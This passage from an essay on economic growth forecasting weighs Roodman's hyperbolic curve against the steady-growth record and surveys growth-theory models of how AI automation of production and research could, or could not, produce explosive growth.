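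The forecast therefore depends largely on how much weight the curve is given, which cannot be determined from the curve itself. Kahneman and Tversky's method works best when there are many comparable cases, such as hundreds of finished construction projects, but there is only one world economy. Roodman also warned against taking the line between inside and outside views too seriously, noting that Hanson's periods are arguably an outside view as well. A forecaster who extrapolated the last 150 years in rich countries could also claim to be taking an outside view.

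### The rival record of steady growth

Since about 1870, income per person in the United States, which economists often use to represent the technological frontier, has grown by about 2% a year. Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy and not an academic economist, compared this record with the longer history of accelerating growth. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extrapolation has it reaching 30% within decades. Extrapolating from the US record instead suggests that income per person will keep growing by about 2% a year until 2100.

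Judging from the raw data alone, Davidson gave some weight to both the steady recent record and the long record of acceleration. He favored the recent record for the near future because its figures are newer and better, and gave the long record more weight as the horizon lengthened. This is sensible, but it leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. He described the resulting attitude as one of ignorance. Growth has risen a great deal before, he argued, and without a better understanding of why, nobody should rule out another rise.

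Measurement errors are unlikely to explain why recent growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. Official statistics don't fully capture the value of new products and free online services, so they may understate recent growth. But figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem, and recent growth would have to be higher relative to past growth to fit the model. Estimates of what people would pay for services such as email also seem too small to close the gap.

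Economists have had trouble explaining the steady growth record without simply assuming it. Davidson put a probability of about 75% on semi-endogenous growth models as the explanation for the modern period. In these models, technology comes from research effort, but each advance makes the next harder, so steady growth needs a steadily growing supply of researchers. As population growth slows, growth in income per person should slow too. Roodman doubts that population accounts for the steadiness, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth per person hardly changed. If he is right, the 2% trend is less well understood than its regularity suggests, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it for another 80 years.

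### What surveyed experts expected

In the most comprehensive expert survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find, the forecasts were much closer to the steady record. The mean forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5% over the century. Roodman's model, by contrast, gives about a 90% chance that growth will exceed 30% in at least one year by 2065.

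The two forecasts do not quite contradict each other, since growth could average less than 5% over a century and still become explosive near the end. Davidson calculated that the experts' answers are technically compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth. He thought this interpretation unlikely, because the answers fit bell curves that imply a chance far below 1%.

He also questioned how much the survey can show. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The organizers showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but not the longer-run acceleration, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. Those choices favored forecasts of steady growth. The survey also predates the large advances in AI since 2021, so it is poor evidence of what economists would say now.

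Several academic economists commented on Davidson's report, including Charles Jones, Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl. Davidson thanks them, but this does not show that they accept his conclusions or Roodman's.

### Why Davidson did not rely on the curve

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too. He did not base this on extrapolating Roodman's curve. His main objection was that models of this kind need more output to lead to more people, and the demographic transition broke that link in developed countries around 1880. This would explain why recent GWP has fallen short of the models' predictions. The models also overpredict income per person in the leading economies since 1900.

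Davidson had a lesser doubt about the model's account of growth before 1900. Most research on very long-run growth emphasizes a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman's difficulty in predicting nineteenth-century growth fits that account. Davidson still thought that the feedback from ideas to output to people was probably important.

Davidson treats the model's recent misses as evidence about when it applies. If it works only while more output can produce more people, its supporters should expect slow growth after the demographic transition, and that slow growth is not evidence against the model's account of earlier centuries. This defense is coherent, but it requires giving up the 2047 forecast, which assumes that the old feedback still operates. On Davidson's reading, that feedback broke more than a century ago, and growth will accelerate again only if something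 replaces it. His candidate is AI that can substitute for human workers and researchers, so that more output again leads to more minds producing ideas.

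## What growth theory adds: Trammell and Korinek's survey and later work

Most economists who study AI and growth start from a standard growth model rather than a historical curve. They let machines in the model do work that only people could do before, and calculate what happens to output. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek wrote the main survey of this research and have revised it repeatedly since 2020. They argue that AI could make growth accelerate again, but Roodman's work has a smaller place in their argument with each revision.

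### Roodman's place in the survey

The survey began as an Oxford working paper, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020). In the conclusion of the February 2023 revision, they cite Hanson and Roodman as forecasters who predict radical increases in growth from the long-run record. They complain that some of the models behind such forecasts, such as Hanson's, lack economic foundations, which makes it hard to tell whether the forces that drove past acceleration are still at work. They do not say whether the complaint covers Roodman's model, though his fitted equation also has no terms for workers or ideas.

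Trammell and Korinek prefer Kremer's model because it includes a cause of accelerating growth, and that cause could return. If AI and robotics keep adding to the pool of effective workers and researchers, the old acceleration should continue. They would dismiss explosive growth if they saw a compelling theoretical reason to think that the long-run rise in growth rates was about to end for good, but they found many ways in which automation could prolong that rise.

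Trammell and Korinek reissued the survey through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in October 2023. The introduction now includes a graph of world output per person since 1500, based on Roodman's data, with a warning that it is not a reliable guide to the exact path of future growth. They use the graph to show that steady exponential growth is not a fact of nature. Because it starts in 1500, it does not rely on the disputed ancient figures. They also removed the comparison of Hanson, Roodman and Kremer from the conclusion, which uses the Industrial Revolution as the precedent for a change in growth.

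In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cite Roodman once, for the claim that population growth in the Malthusian past was "arguably roughly hyperbolic". They still say that growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution and might speed up again, but Roodman and Garfinkel would both accept that. The survey was published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. None of the passages that cite Roodman assesses the 2047 forecast.

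### Machines in place of people

Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations behind Kremer's model also describe an automated economy if machines take the place of people. Population no longer rises with output, but the number of machines can grow as fast as their owners reinvest, regardless of birth rates.

This works only if machines are good enough substitutes for workers. At present, capital and labor are complements, so adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI made capital and labor gross substitutes (with an elasticity of substitution above one), plentiful machines could sustain growth by themselves.

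In the model that Trammell and Korinek use for full automation, population is fixed and machines do research as well as production:

output = A × K^α

growth rate of A = c × K^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital and c is a constant. The exponent α is the percentage increase in output from 1% more capital. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

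Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1%, and if capital keeps pace with output, the extra capital raises output by another α%, which leads to more capital, and so on. The total increase in capital comes to 1/(1 − α)%. That speeds up research by λ/(1 − α)%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas slows it by β%. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if

λ/(1 − α) > β

Dividing both sides by β gives (λ/β)/(1 − α) > 1, which is easier to check against data. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3. The table applies that estimate to three values of α.

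| Capital exponent α | Situation | (λ/β)/(1 − α) | Growth with a fixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Capital's share of income today | 0.5 | Slows down |
| 2/3 | Threshold | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.95 | Automated production | 6.7 | Hyperbolic |

The last row sets α to 0.95 instead of 1 because nobody can manufacture more land or natural resources, which earn just under 5% of income. In the model, full automation of production would raise long-run output growth from 1.5% a year (α = 1/3) to 20% (α = 0.95), even if technology kept growing at a constant 1% a year.

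The model does not predict when an explosion would happen. Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of λ to β, and Trammell and Korinek note that both could be very low or both very high. If both are very low, extra research effort hardly changes the pace of progress, and the acceleration could be slow. The calculation also assumes that natural resources keep their small share of income. If natural resources prove harder to replace, their share will rise and growth could eventually slow, though Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

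### How much the argument depends on history

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach the same condition from a similar model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review they wrote as researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Using 0.32 for Bloom's ratio, they find that growth is hyperbolic whenever the capital exponent is above 0.68.

Trammell and Korinek cite Roodman and Garfinkel as the two sides of a "reasonable debate" about how well models of gradual acceleration fit the distant past and how reliable the data are. They think semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress depends on a growing supply of researchers, explains both the early acceleration and the slower growth since population growth fell. But they would still find the argument about AI persuasive if the theory turned out to explain economic history poorly, so someone who rejects Roodman's curve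 can still accept their case.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require technological progress. They estimate that the hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, and each system could do an average American worker's job, an economy that saved 20% of its income could build new AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. This requires AI that can replace workers across the economy, including in physical jobs. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure.

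Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticizes both Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review but doesn't mention Roodman. He argues that explosive growth follows trivially once a model lets output produce more workers without limit. He also calls the models fragile, because in the simplest version a capital exponent even slightly below one brings back diminishing returns.

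That criticism is right about the simplest version of the model but not about the version that includes research, where growth is hyperbolic if the capital exponent is above about two-thirds. Hammond replies that the research ratio will not stay at 0.32 and should drift toward zero without a major breakthrough. But with a capital exponent of 0.95, growth remains hyperbolic until the ratio drops below 0.05, about a sixth of its estimated value. If the exponent were only 0.8, a fall to 0.2 would end hyperbolic growth, so Hammond's objection is much stronger if important inputs besides natural resources remain scarce.

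Hammond gives Qatar's guest workers as an example of diminishing returns, arguing that an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made each additional worker worth very little. Trammell and Korinek also compare robots to immigrants, but they conclude that if the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for them. The two accounts differ over whether everything else can expand along with the workforce.

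Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one industry mean increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with those. Someone also has to want the output, and he expects the rich to lose interest in having more because people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this would stop the acceleration only if the value of extra consumption fell more and more steeply as people grew richer. Hammond is in effect claiming that it would, but economists cannot determine from growth theory whether he is right.

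Hammond's own forecast does rely on history. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, with rare breaks when the amounts get larger. Philippon dates these breaks to the late seventeenth century, about 1830 and about 1930. Hammond expects AI to cause another break and a possibly dramatic but temporary rise in growth, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His view is close to the step-change hypothesis, with the addition that percentage growth declines between steps.

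### Why automating research may not be enough

AI could automate research long before it automates construction, nursing or farming. The first row of the table shows this case, in which machines do the research but the capital exponent in production is still 1/3. The feedback is then only half as strong as hyperbolic growth requires. New ideas raise output, but because production is still short of workers, the extra output does not lead to enough additional research to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

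Trammell and Korinek also consider a stricter case, in which production needs workers and machines in roughly fixed proportions. Then λ itself must exceed β, and the estimate of 1/3 is far too low to meet that condition. If population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth rate from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

There could still be a burst of progress along the way. They calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A temporary burst could become permanent if the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production.

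The ratio of 1/3 may also be too low for AI. Researchers' average ability has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Adjusting for that decline raises the estimate to about 3/5, which would raise the figure in the table's first row from 0.5 to 0.9, still just below one. Estimates are about 5 for semiconductors and above one for software, but these industries may owe some of their progress to ideas from elsewhere.

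Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a fourth co-author model those connections directly in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

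Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, so the six-year figure does not depend on whether population grew faster after the year 1 than before it. But the simulation starts from complete automation of software research, so it forecasts what would follow that automation without predicting when it will happen.

Trammell (2026) has since questioned these models' shared assumption that progress can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ideas also differ from goods in that a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing.

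Trammell, whose article does not mention Roodman, argues that the outcome depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing up research. If that ability keeps pace with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could be delayed, or growth could settle at a higher but steady rate. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone measures this, the past relationship between researchers and progress is weak evidence about what would happen with thousands of times as many researchers.

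### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Economists have developed the objection about bottlenecks further than any other. Charles Jones, one of the economists who commented on Davidson's 2021 report, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

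A simple version of the task model in Trammell and Korinek's survey shows how this works. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is one-half, and machines are so plentiful that automated tasks never hold anything up. Then

output = workers / (share of tasks not automated)²

Automating half the tasks multiplies output by four. Part of that gain comes from moving workers to the remaining tasks, which doubles the number of workers on each. Automating 90% multiplies output by 100. Each gain is a one-time increase, so growth stops if automation stops. To keep output growing by 30% a year, the economy would have to automate about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

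In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a richer model of this kind to study major sectors of the US economy. They find that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for about half of past growth.

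The March 2026 draft includes a warning that its numbers may change, and they already have. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a productivity gap of at least five points, though on a somewhat different measure. The study uses recent US data, so doubts about ancient population figures do not affect it.

Jones and Tonetti's projections cover a wide range. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where progress everywhere resembles that of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, less than half the threshold for explosive growth. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts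 growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

The two sides agree on more than one would guess from these numbers. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and Jones argues that the last bottlenecks will take a long time to remove. Korinek and Jones also worked together, with other colleagues, on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which offers modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

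Nobody has a good measure of how many hard tasks remain. Trammell and Korinek warn that counting the tasks in today's jobs probably understates how far away full automation is, since new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. They also argue that new tasks cannot preserve human work forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

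Economic statistics may give little warning of a growth explosion. The economist William Nordhaus tested for signs that should precede one and found few, and Trammell and Korinek report that updating his tests to 2025 does not change the result. But they add that if AI automates research first, growth could look ordinary until shortly before it takes off.
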